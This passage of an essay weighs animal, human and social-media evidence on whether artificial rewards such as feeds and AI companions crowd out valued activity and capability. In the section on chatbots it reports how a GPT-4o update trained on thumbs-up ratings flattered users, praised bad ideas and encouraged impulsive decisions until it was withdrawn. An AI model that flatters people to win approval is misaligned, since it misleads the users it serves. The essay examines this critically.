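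In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) gave 16 rats access to water only during a daily 30-minute session, when they could get it by pressing a lever. For four days, a second lever on the opposite wall delivered stimulation. Eight of the rats almost completely neglected the water, while the other eight kept drinking at a steady rate. After a rest, the experimenters repeated the test with food, and the eight rats that had neglected the water neglected the food too.

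The rats chose stimulation over food and water while they still needed both. The current had not removed their hunger or thirst. Rossi and Stutz had recorded the timing of each rat's presses on magnetic tape. When they played the tape back, so that the rat received the same stimulation without pressing, it ate and drank about as much as usual. Seven of the eight rats had electrodes directly in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and none of the rats that kept eating did.

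In 1964 Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer instead gave rats access to stimulation, food and water around the clock for weeks. The rats pressed the lever an enormous number of times, but they stopped to eat, drink and sleep, and they stayed healthy.

The same preference for the lever can make a rat waste away on one schedule but not on another. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rat spends 80% of its available time at the lever. With one 30-minute session a day, it has six minutes left to eat and drink. With 24-hour access, it has almost five hours, which is plenty. Rationing also stops the rat from correcting its mistake, because if it gets hungry in the evening, it can't eat until the next session, when the stimulation lever is back too.

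Within the session, the current was still the stronger reward. The eight rats showed no substantial return to food or water over the four days, even though they must have been getting hungrier and thirstier.

The effort a reward requires also matters. *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal's review of research on brain stimulation, describes experiments in which rats had to press more and more times for each reward. The rats took much less stimulation as the number of presses rose, but when food required more presses and they could get it nowhere else, they worked harder and kept their intake nearly constant. Economists would say that demand for stimulation was elastic and demand for food was inelastic. So a rat that prefers stimulation to food when both take few presses may still protect its food supply when both take many.

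Preference also depends on recent experience. Shizgal reports two experiments in which thirsty rats chose electrical stimulation over water if the experimenters had given them a free burst of it shortly beforehand. Otherwise, they chose water.

### Drugs without limit

Experiments with drugs fit the popular story better. Johanson, Balster and Bonese (1976) let rhesus monkeys press a lever to inject themselves with unlimited amounts of cocaine or other stimulants. Many of the monkeys died, although others resumed eating after a while. Bozarth and Wise (1985) gave rats unlimited access to either cocaine or heroin for 30 days. The death rate was 90% on cocaine and 36% on heroin. Heroin was much less deadly than cocaine, but the deaths it caused still count against Pearce's claim that animals will "happily" take it indefinitely and still find time to eat and sleep.

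These animals died despite having continuous access, which seems to contradict the lesson from Valenstein and Beer, but the cocaine itself may have killed them. It suppresses appetite, keeps animals awake and can cause fatal convulsions, so a rat that takes too much may die of poisoning rather than neglect. Neither electrical stimulation nor a video feed is comparably toxic. The drug experiments are therefore a poor guide to how far a reward by itself will make an animal neglect its needs. The animals also usually lived alone in bare cages, with little to do except take the drug.

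### When there is something better to do

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Bruce Alexander and his colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada wondered whether the bare cage was to blame. They built Rat Park, an enclosure with about 200 times the floor area of a standard cage, where rats of both sexes lived together with things to climb on and hide in. The rats could drink plain water or a sweetened morphine solution. Rats in standard cages drank far more morphine than those in Rat Park, about 19 times as much in one condition.

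Later studies have given mixed support to the Rat Park finding. Petrie (1996) failed to reproduce it. In other experiments, company or a more interesting cage sometimes reduced drug-taking and sometimes made little difference, depending on the drug and on when the animals were isolated. The original groups were small, and because morphine is bitter, differences in how the rats reacted to the taste could have affected how much they drank. Rat Park is a good reason to distrust results from bare cages, but it doesn't show that a pleasant environment prevents addiction.

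Experiments that make animals choose directly between a drug and something else give clearer results. In *Intense sweetness surpasses cocaine reward*, Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let rats choose on each trial between a lever that delivered an injection of cocaine and one that delivered water sweetened with saccharin. 94% of the rats preferred the saccharin. Raising the dose of cocaine did not reverse the preference, and even rats that had been taking more and more cocaine mostly switched to saccharin.

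Saccharin has no calories, so the rats were pursuing sweetness, a fitness cue, without the food it normally signals. They gave up one artificial reward for another, though people often cite the experiment as evidence that ordinary pleasures can beat drugs. It shows that cocaine isn't irresistible, and perhaps also that an imitation of a natural reward can be very effective without acting directly on the brain.

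Company is a better test because another rat is a real reward. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro and colleagues (2018) trained rats to press one lever for methamphetamine or heroin, and another to briefly open a door to a second rat. Given the choice, the rats nearly always chose company, including those with a long history of taking the drug. But they began to go back to the drug if the door opened only after a delay, or if pressing its lever sometimes shocked their feet.

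### Wanting without liking

Olds and many others assumed that a rat that presses a lever thousands of times must be enjoying itself. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have spent decades arguing that this confuses wanting, the drive to obtain a reward, with liking, the pleasure of having it. Their case for separating the two goes roughly as follows:

1. Liking can be measured without asking an animal to work. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.
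2. Without dopamine, wanting disappears but liking remains. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain stop seeking food, and will starve unless somebody feeds them through a tube. But when an experimenter puts sugar on their tongues, they lick their lips as much as before.
3. Wanting can also increase on its own. Stimulating the hypothalamus through an electrode can make a rat eat greedily, yet it shows no more sign of enjoying the taste, and sometimes it shows more disgust.
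4. Drugs can make this gap permanent, or nearly so. Repeated use makes the wanting system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. An addict may therefore crave a drug more and more and enjoy it less and less.

A lip-lick is still only indirect evidence of pleasure, since rats can't tell us how they feel. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* describes an experiment that avoids this problem by using a painful stimulus. Researchers used laser light to activate part of the amygdala while rats encountered a rod that shocked them. The rats became attracted to the rod and repeatedly went back to touch it, although it hurt them each time.

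To test whether the rats put up with the shock because the laser was so pleasant, the researchers let them touch a metal spout to get the laser by itself. Only 7 of 29 did so reliably, and the other 22 mostly ignored it. Most of the rats made little effort to get the laser alone, even though it could make them pursue an object that caused them pain.

Shizgal reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion from different reasoning. He thinks the current imitates a brain signal for how much something is worth. That signal can steer an animal's behaviour without the animal being aware of it, but when the animal is aware of it, it may feel like pleasure. On this view, the rats may or may not have enjoyed the current, and we can't tell which from how often they pressed the lever.

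If that is right, heavy use of a product is stronger evidence that people want it than that they like it. This distinction matters as much for AI companions as for feeds.

### People with electrodes

From the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients in New Orleans who had severe conditions such as epilepsy and schizophrenia. He later gave some of them buttons so that they, like the rats, could stimulate their own brains. According to The Conversation, they described extreme pleasure and an overwhelming urge to repeat it, and one called the sensation "better than sex". A patient known as B-19 pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, or about 500 times an hour, well below the rate of Olds and Milner's rats.

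Heath's *Electrical self-stimulation of the brain in man* (1963) reports that the patient known as B-10 found another button more pleasant than the one he pressed most often. The one he pressed most often made him irritable, but he explained that it also made him feel he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing to try to recall it. This human case is useful because B-10 could say why he worked hard for a stimulus he didn't much enjoy.

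Heath's reports are weak evidence. He studied very few patients and had no proper comparison group. The patients were seriously ill and depended on him for treatment, so they had reason to tell him what he hoped to hear, and it is doubtful that they could refuse freely. He tried to change the sexual orientation of B-19, who was gay, and convinced himself that he had succeeded, although there is no evidence that he had. He also claimed that he could induce symptoms of schizophrenia in healthy people by giving them blood from patients, but other scientists could not reproduce this. His reports show that stimulation can be very compelling for some people, but we can't use them to estimate how many.

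Portenoy and colleagues described a better documented case in 1986, which Turchin and Denkenberger quote. Surgeons had given a woman an electrode in the thalamus, deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. It also produced erotic sensations, and she began turning up the current for short bursts, though she never reached orgasm. At the worst stage she stimulated herself all day despite heart palpitations and other symptoms, and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she turned the dial with, and she tampered with the device to get more stimulation.

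She also begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time demanded it back after a short break. This was an extreme self-control problem. Because she herself wanted the stimulator taken away at least some of the time, it is hard to describe her as having found bliss and sensibly preferred it to ordinary life.

But she is only one patient, and such reports are rare, even though surgeons have since implanted electrodes in well over 100,000 people, mainly to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. That is only mildly reassuring, because the usual targets are not the sites that rats work hardest to stimulate, and doctors limit how far patients can adjust the current. Pearce claims that only people who are depressed or deeply unhappy stimulate themselves compulsively. The known cases fit this claim, but surgeons don't implant electrodes in healthy, contented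 people for comparison.

### Soldiers who used heroin

The most useful human evidence on the role of surroundings comes from the Vietnam War. Heroin was cheap, pure and easy to get there, and by 1971 American officials feared that thousands of addicted soldiers would soon come home. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed about 900 enlisted men who had left Vietnam that September. Nearly half had tried heroin or opium there, and about one in five had been addicted.

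Most of those who had been addicted recovered. Only 5% became addicted again within ten months of their return, and 12% within three years. About half used heroin or a similar drug at least once after coming home, but most of these did not become addicted again. At the time, many experts thought heroin addiction was close to incurable, a view they had formed mainly from patients who kept returning for treatment.

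The men's surroundings had changed in almost every way at once. They had left behind danger, boredom, friends who used heroin, and cheap heroin. At home, the drug was expensive, weaker and illegal, and they had jobs and families to go to. The Army also tested soldiers' urine before letting them fly home, which gave them a strong reason to stop. We therefore can't tell from Robins's figures which of these changes mattered most. The figures do show that a very strong reward can stop controlling most people's behaviour when their lives change, even if nothing has first altered their brains to make them more resistant.

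### From the lever to the feed

In experiments, strong artificial rewards can displace even eating and drinking, but mostly when the alternatives are poor or the time available for them is short. Most animals with constant, easy access to food and company can use an artificial reward heavily and still look after themselves. The main exception is highly toxic drugs such as cocaine.

Having both the feed and food available day and night may not protect phone users, because their free time is limited. Somebody who gets home at seven, cooks, and puts the children to bed may have 90 minutes left. If the feed takes 80% of that, only 18 minutes remain for a book, a friend or a musical instrument. That evening is closer to Rossi and Stutz's half-hour session than to the round-the-clock access in Valenstein and Beer's experiment.

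A rat that misses meals becomes hungrier and will work harder if food becomes harder to get. Most skills have no equivalent of hunger, so somebody who stops reading does not feel a growing need to read. Rats with continuous access to an artificial reward keep eating, which is good evidence that such rewards seldom threaten survival directly, but much weaker evidence that people will keep practising the skills a society needs.

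Friendship is probably better protected than reading, because people who see too little of others often feel lonely. But Venniro's rats chose company most reliably when it was immediate and painless, and meeting a friend usually takes some arranging.

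## Do engagement-maximising products give people what they want?

A feed chooses what to show based on what the user did with earlier items, unlike the lever in a rat's box, which delivered whatever current the experimenters had set. In principle, a feed could therefore learn to serve people's considered wishes as well as their cravings. What it learns depends largely on which actions count towards an item's score.

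### How a feed picks the next post

X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because it has published much of the code behind its feed, including a major update in August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of the update, describes how the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts for a user and ranks them:

1. A model predicts about sixty things the user might do with each post, such as like it, reply, watch the video, mute the author or report it. It also predicts how many seconds the user will spend looking at it.
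2. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight.
3. It adds up the results to give the post a score.
4. After some adjustments, such as marking down a second post by the same author, it shows the posts with the highest scores.

As a formula, with *p* for each prediction and *w* for its weight:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Social Media Today lists the main weights. A like is worth 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying the link to share elsewhere about 20. Pressing "not interested" is worth −43 and reporting a post −234. The weights apply to the chance that this particular user will take each action, not to a count of what others have done, so it is wrong to conclude, as some people did, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that without a large weight they would hardly affect the score.

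Suppose a nurse opens the app and the system chooses between two posts. One explains a change to her pension. The other is from a columnist sneering at nurses who ask for more pay. She follows both accounts, and neither follows her back. The weights below are X's, but the predictions are invented.

| Prediction | Weight | Pension post | Adds | Columnist's post | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 2% | 0.010 |
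| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 12% | 0.600 |
| Repost | 1 | 3% | 0.030 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Time spent looking | 0.004 per second | 30 seconds | 0.120 | 20 seconds | 0.080 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.5% | −0.215 |
| **Score** | | | **0.257** | | **0.495** |

The columnist's post wins easily because the nurse is likely to argue with him. If asked the next morning which post she was glad to have seen, she would say the one about her pension. She can tell the system this by pressing "not interested" on the columnist's post, which would have lost if the system had put her chance of doing so at 1.1% instead of 0.5%. But few people bother to press it, and arguing is more tempting.

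The company can also change the weights. X now adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by people who follow the user back. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger. He also said that favouring friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data. The change would not have been enough in the nurse's case. Even if a friend had written the pension post, its score would have risen only to about 0.41.

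Outsiders cannot tell from Twitter's published code how often its algorithm picks the wrong post. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the company cannot release the trained models without violating users' privacy, so outsiders can't run them. Researchers have to ask people about their own feeds instead.

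### Asking people about their feeds

Economists distinguish between revealed preference, which is what people choose, and stated preference, which is what they say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

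Milli and colleagues report that users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a ranked tweet picked at random would be rated higher than an unranked one about 52 times in 100. Among political tweets, users preferred the unranked ones by 0.18 standard deviations, so the unranked tweet would be rated higher about 55 times in 100. The political tweets that the ranking selected were also much angrier.

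The ranked feed made people feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions the survey measured. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, since a company wants its users to come back. The ranking seems to have favoured tweets that provoked strong feelings, pleasant or not.

Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by stated preference. The new feed was happier and less angry. It was also less partisan, mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards opponents. A feed that gave people what they said they wanted might therefore do little to help a divided society work together. However, the researchers had few tweets to choose from, and about half of those had already been selected for engagement.

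For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 about 19 values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to judge which values the posts in their feeds expressed. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the ones the ranking promoted tended to go against people's values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study the promoted posts very slightly matched Republicans' values.

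Replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs, and X weighted replies heavily. The evidence about replies is thin. The researchers had 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, as in engagement generally, that is only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the paper in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper found the opposite for likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies.

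Values are also an imperfect guide to what somebody wants from an app. A devout person may open X to read about football, and a feed full of football would then look like a mismatch with their values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) took a more direct approach and let people choose which values their feed should promote. The resulting ranking was uncorrelated with the engagement feed's, which means the engagement feed neither favoured nor worked against the values they had chosen.

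Stated preferences can also misrepresent what people want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished the posts that draw engagement from those an ideal feed would put first, but some of their answers were about what other people ought to see. A person can believe that everyone should read more foreign news and still not want to read it after work. The surveys show that engagement is a poor measure of considered preference, especially for politics, but they can't show how much of their time on these products people regret.

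### Time people would rather not have spent

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured this in an experiment that changed how much people used their phones. It began in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time, and was first published in full in 2022. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a summary for policymakers, describes two treatments.

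The first tested whether use is habit-forming. For three weeks, some participants received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments had stopped, they were still using these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, because using them less had made it easier to keep using them less.

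The second treatment tested self-control. Participants could set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day, and the phone would block the app when they reached it. Nobody paid them to use this tool, but 89% did. A person with no self-control problem would have no use for it, since they could stop without it. Participants' average app use fell by 22 minutes a day and stayed down for twelve weeks. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

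The economists combined these results in a model and estimated that people would use social media 48 minutes less a day, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. That implies a drop from about two and a half hours a day to about an hour and three-quarters. Only the 22-minute reduction from the limits was observed directly. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

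Robin Hanson's exception for people who underestimate their self-control problems seems to apply here. Allcott and colleagues found that participants were partly unaware of their own self-control problems and paid little attention to how today's use would increase tomorrow's. Most participants still adopted the limits when someone helped them with the setup, but the researchers think fewer would have done so without that help.

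Paying people to use their phones less improved their overall well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they felt more able to concentrate and less distracted. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to detect. The experiment took place during the first year of the pandemic, before short video had spread through most of these apps, and it included no children. The 31% estimate could be higher now, and adjusting the sample to resemble the American population raised it.

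### Is heavy use a sign of value?

People would choose to spend two-thirds of the time in that estimate, and defenders of engagement-maximising products can reasonably emphasise this larger share. People are free to close the app, and what they do every day may be better evidence of what they value than what they tell a researcher. Survey respondents are tempted to give respectable answers, whereas someone who watches cooking videos for an hour a day gives up other uses of that hour.

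Twitter's engineers made a similar claim for ranking in an article published by TensorFlow (2019), Google's machine-learning project. They wrote that both usage figures and user surveys showed people were more satisfied when the best tweets came first. Twitter had an interest in saying so and published no figures in the article, but the claim is consistent with the small overall preference for ranked tweets that Milli and colleagues found four years later.

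Economists estimate the benefit of a platform by asking how much they would have to pay people to stop using it. This measures consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. Because social media is free, the surplus is its whole value to them. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates of $50 billion to over $300 billion a year in the United States for a single platform. They estimate that self-control problems cost $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. On these figures, people overuse social media but still gain much more than they lose.

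Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that this standard measure is flawed because it takes everyone else's use as given. A student may ask for the same amount of money to leave TikTok whether they love the videos or dread being the only one who hasn't seen them.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments that offered college students real money to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. In their 2023 draft, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok while their fellow students stayed on it, and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone leave TikTok, themselves included, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

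A little algebra separates the two motives. Let *v* be what the app is worth to a student compared with a world where nobody uses it, and let *c* be the cost of being the only one to leave. Somebody leaving alone loses both, and somebody leaving with everyone else loses only *v*. For TikTok:

v + c = 59 and v = −28, so c = 87

By this calculation, the average user loses $28 from TikTok's existence but stays because leaving while others stay would cost $87. For Instagram, the figures are $10 and $57. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the two situations differ only in whether the user is left out. Students on a campus also depend on each other's company more than most people do, and *c* may be close to zero for a pensioner who watches gardening videos alone.

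Still, the result undermines the strongest evidence that heavy use reflects real value. It is also weaker support for wirehead collapse than it first appears, because the conjecture requires people to prefer the artificial reward to the alternative. These students would have preferred the alternative, but each kept using the product because the others did. Their situation is more like an arms race than an addiction. It can last just as long, but the people in it have a reason to welcome a rule that frees them all at once.

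James Williams, a former Google strategist who became a philosopher, would object to weighing benefits against harms. Williams (2018), in *Freedom of Attention*, argues that the goals of attention technology "are not our goals", and that such weighing accepts that a product may work against its users as long as it gives them something in return. He also refuses to wait for randomised trials, and compares waiting for them to asking for proof that an advancing army has bullets in its guns.

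His point about goals is sound. The nurse wanted to keep up with her pension, and nothing in the score represents that. But his comparison with an army takes for granted what the trials are meant to find out. A bakery's goal is to sell cakes, which isn't its customers' goal, yet most of them are happy with the arrangement. Whether a mismatch of goals does serious harm depends on how far the product departs from what people want. We need evidence to judge that, although he would rather not wait for it.

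### Chatbots that learn from approval

Developers can train chatbots on people's reactions too, even though a chatbot does not choose from a stock of posts. OpenAI described what went wrong with one such attempt in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them, praised bad ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

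Developers who train a model this way reward it for answers that score well on several measures. For this update, OpenAI added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main measure, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the people who tried it seemed to like it.

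In this case, thumbs-up ratings failed to reflect what people wanted on reflection, in a similar way to time spent on a video, even though giving a rating is more deliberate. Each compliment was pleasant enough to earn a good rating, but people disliked a chatbot that complimented everything. Rating answers one at a time misses this cumulative effect.

The episode is also mildly reassuring, since users noticed within days and the company reversed the change. But this flattery was so crude that people shared ridiculous examples of it. If a model were only a little too agreeable, or adjusted its flattery to each person, users would be less likely to notice and would probably rate it higher.

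In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used it for longer each day were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

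The researchers asked participants to use the companion for at least five minutes a day, and over nearly a month they averaged little more than that. Although the companion was patient and attentive, the typical participant treated using it as a task to complete. A small number used it far more, which resembles the uneven pattern that Allcott and colleagues found for social media.

However, people who sign up for a study may not want an AI friend. In a larger set of trials with about 3,500 people, reported in late 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Participants found a moderately relationship-seeking version most appealing. A month of conversations left people with signs of attachment but produced no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

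If wanting had separated from liking, we would expect people to become attached to companions without benefiting from them. This pattern isn't proof, because people can enjoy things, such as cake, that don't make them healthier. To demonstrate a separation in Berridge and Robinson's sense, researchers would have to show that people's desire for the conversations held steady or grew while their enjoyment faded. The trials do suggest that a companion can be too warm. If appeal peaks at a moderate level of warmth, a company that keeps making its companion more affectionate will eventually put people off.

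Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and reported in November 2026 that 33% had used AI for companionship. Those who treated it as a friend tended to be lonelier, though again the loneliness may have come first. About 93% said that they had at least one strong friendship in person. The survey doesn't show whether these friendships had become shallower or whether friends saw each other less often.

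### Feeds made by machines

AI-generated video is a more direct test of whether people can resist made-to-order rewards. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app where every clip was AI-generated and users could put themselves and their friends into the scenes. Sora was downloaded a million times in less than five days and topped Apple's American app chart. Interest faded over the winter, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

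OpenAI closed the product partly because video is expensive to make and the company had other uses for its computers. But a true superstimulus would have kept its users, and this one seems to have appealed mostly as a novelty. A feed without people in it may lack something that viewers want from video, such as knowing that what they are watching really happened.

AI-generated clips still reach people through ordinary feeds, where they compete with everything else and the ranking keeps showing those that hold attention. Kuaishou's system for making advertisements to fit each user's interests works this way, and its gains so far have been modest. The failure of an entirely AI-generated feed is therefore good evidence against the strongest predictions for 2025, but weaker evidence about a feed in which the AI-generated share grows without anyone choosing it.

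### Is the attraction still rising?

A product can depart from people's considered preferences without threatening a civilisation, as long as the gap stays about the same size. The argument for collapse requires artificial rewards to keep getting more attractive.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased their engagement. But this compares ranking with no ranking, and most platforms introduced ranking years ago, so the result doesn't show how much further engagement could rise.

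If a company found a hundred independent changes that each raised viewing time by 1%, people would watch 2.7 times as much. Large platforms have tested far more than a hundred changes, and total use has not grown like this, so the gains must often overlap, wear off or take time from rival apps.

Total use may even have fallen. In October 2025 John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* analysed the research company GWI's surveys of about 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. Time spent on social media peaked in 2022 and had fallen by nearly 10%, to two hours and 20 minutes a day, by the end of 2024. Young people, who had been the heaviest users, cut back the most. In North America, however, use was still rising.

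The toy model measures the attraction of artificial rewards relative to everything else, so a fall in the share of time people spend on them means their attraction has fallen. But these surveys rely on people's own estimates and cover only social media. Someone who has moved from Instagram to a game, a streaming service or an AI companion is still spending time on artificial rewards. No comparable data series covers all of these together, and the figures end before AI companions and generated video became common.

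The amount of time available could also grow. Williams points out that driverless cars would give people more hours for companies to compete over. A commuter who now watches the road for an hour a day could spend that hour watching a feed, even if the feed had not become any more attractive.

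## Is human capability falling, and is entertainment technology the cause?

The hours people spend on feeds matter to a civilisation mainly if they leave people less able to do things for themselves. The largest regular check on this ability is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run it since 2000. Fifteen-year-olds take a two-hour test of whether they can use what they know, for example to judge the claims in a text or find the evidence in a graph. They don't revise for it, and it doesn't count towards their grades.

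### The 2025 school tests

*Insights and Interpretations* (Schleicher, 2026), the OECD's overview of PISA 2025, reports that more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and regions took part. The average for OECD countries was the lowest yet in reading, mathematics and science. Reading has fallen furthest. *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026), published by Reuters, reports that the reading average fell from a peak of 501 points in 2012 to 466 in 2025. Those figures probably cover only the 23 OECD countries with a long run of results, since the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* gives a 2025 average of 461 for all members.

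| Subject | OECD countries, 2015 to 2025 | Other countries, 2015 to 2025 | OECD countries, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 points | −16 points | −14 points |
| Mathematics | −22 points | −8 points | −9 points |
| Science | −7 points | Little change | No significant change |

Students aged about 15 usually gain 20 points in a year of school. By that measure, 15-year-olds in OECD countries read about as well in 2025 as students at least a year younger did in 2015. The measure is rough because the yearly gain in reading ranges from about 11 points in Serbia to 34 in Scotland. But the weakest students now struggle with simple texts and utility bills, and the OECD estimates that the share of students below the basic level in all three subjects rose from 16% to 20% in three years.

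A general loss of ability is unlikely, because the same generation, with the same phones, lost 28 points in reading but only 7 in science.

Students have become much worse at reading long texts. Between 2018 and 2022 they also got worse at evaluating what they had read and combining information from several sources, while their ability to find a single fact declined least. More students now rush. The reading test opens with simple statements that measure how fluently students read, and the share who answered these quickly and wrongly rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. (The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* gives the later figure as 9%.) We would expect this from people used to swiping past anything slow, but a student who reads well and sees no point in the test would do the same.

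Between 2022 and 2025, PISA reading scores fell by 20 points among better-off students but by only 4 among disadvantaged students. One possible reason is that videos were more likely to replace books for better-off children. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on the PISA results. Over the whole decade, the weakest readers fell further than the strongest, so the recent fall among better-off students does not mean that the best readers declined most.

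The differences between countries are hard to explain by phones alone. In the three years to 2025, reading scores fell by 45 points in Latvia and 29 in Denmark, did not change in the United Kingdom, and rose by 16 in Türkiye. Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026) reports that scores also fell in Australia, Canada and Ireland. Yet British teenagers have the same apps as Irish ones. Phones might have lowered scores everywhere while good schools made up for it in some places, but something else must explain most of the difference between Latvia's fall and Türkiye's rise.

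### What PISA found about screens

Students in OECD countries use digital devices for about six hours on a typical weekday, including 3.4 hours for leisure, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. The OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) reports that the share of students who spend more than an hour a day on social media rose by almost six percentage points between 2022 and 2025.

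However, students spent less total leisure time on devices outside school. The share who spent more than two hours a day this way fell by six percentage points, apparently because students spent less time looking things up and making things of their own. Reading scores therefore fell by 14 points while teenagers were cutting their leisure screen time. Anyone who blames screens for the lower scores has to argue that an hour of social media does more harm than an hour of what it replaced. That is plausible, but it differs from the usual argument that teenagers are harmed by spending more time on screens.

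PISA also compares students who use devices in different ways:

- Students who used devices for fun at school for up to an hour a day had the highest science scores, and scores fell steadily with longer use.
- Using devices for learning at school went with better science scores up to about five hours a day.
- 28% of students said that devices distracted their classmates in most or all science lessons. In 59 of 82 school systems, students who said so had lower science scores.
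- In an earlier analysis, the OECD's *What are the trade-offs between learning and digital leisure outside of school?*, students who spent too much time on digital leisure did less homework and had lower mathematics scores.

All of these are correlations. A student who can't follow the lesson has more reason to take out a phone, and a badly run classroom could cause both the distraction and the low scores.

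### Adults and conscripts

A fall in capability among 15-year-olds takes a long time to affect the workforce that runs hospitals and power grids, because only about one in fifty people of working age is a newcomer in any one year.

The OECD's latest Survey of Adult Skills tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and regions in 2022 and 2023. Over the previous decade, literacy had improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and had stagnated or declined everywhere else. Numeracy rose in eight countries. But 15-year-olds in Finland and Denmark now read much worse than in 2015, with scores down around 55 points in Finland and 39 in Denmark. The adults who did well there went to school before that decline, so the survey results may reflect schooling in the 1980s and 1990s as much as anything that has happened since.

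Norway has a longer record, because it tests young men for military service. IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but in some they later fell. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) examined Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose until the cohorts born in the mid-1970s and then fell, and the researchers found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so the pattern cannot be explained by immigration or by less intelligent parents having more children. Something in the men's surroundings must have changed, but Bratsberg and Rogeberg say their data don't show what.

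Feeds can't have caused this reversal, because the youngest of these men took the test in about 2010, when smartphones were new and short-video apps did not exist. They can't explain the reversals elsewhere either. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites reports of reversals in 13 countries, from research centred no later than 2007.

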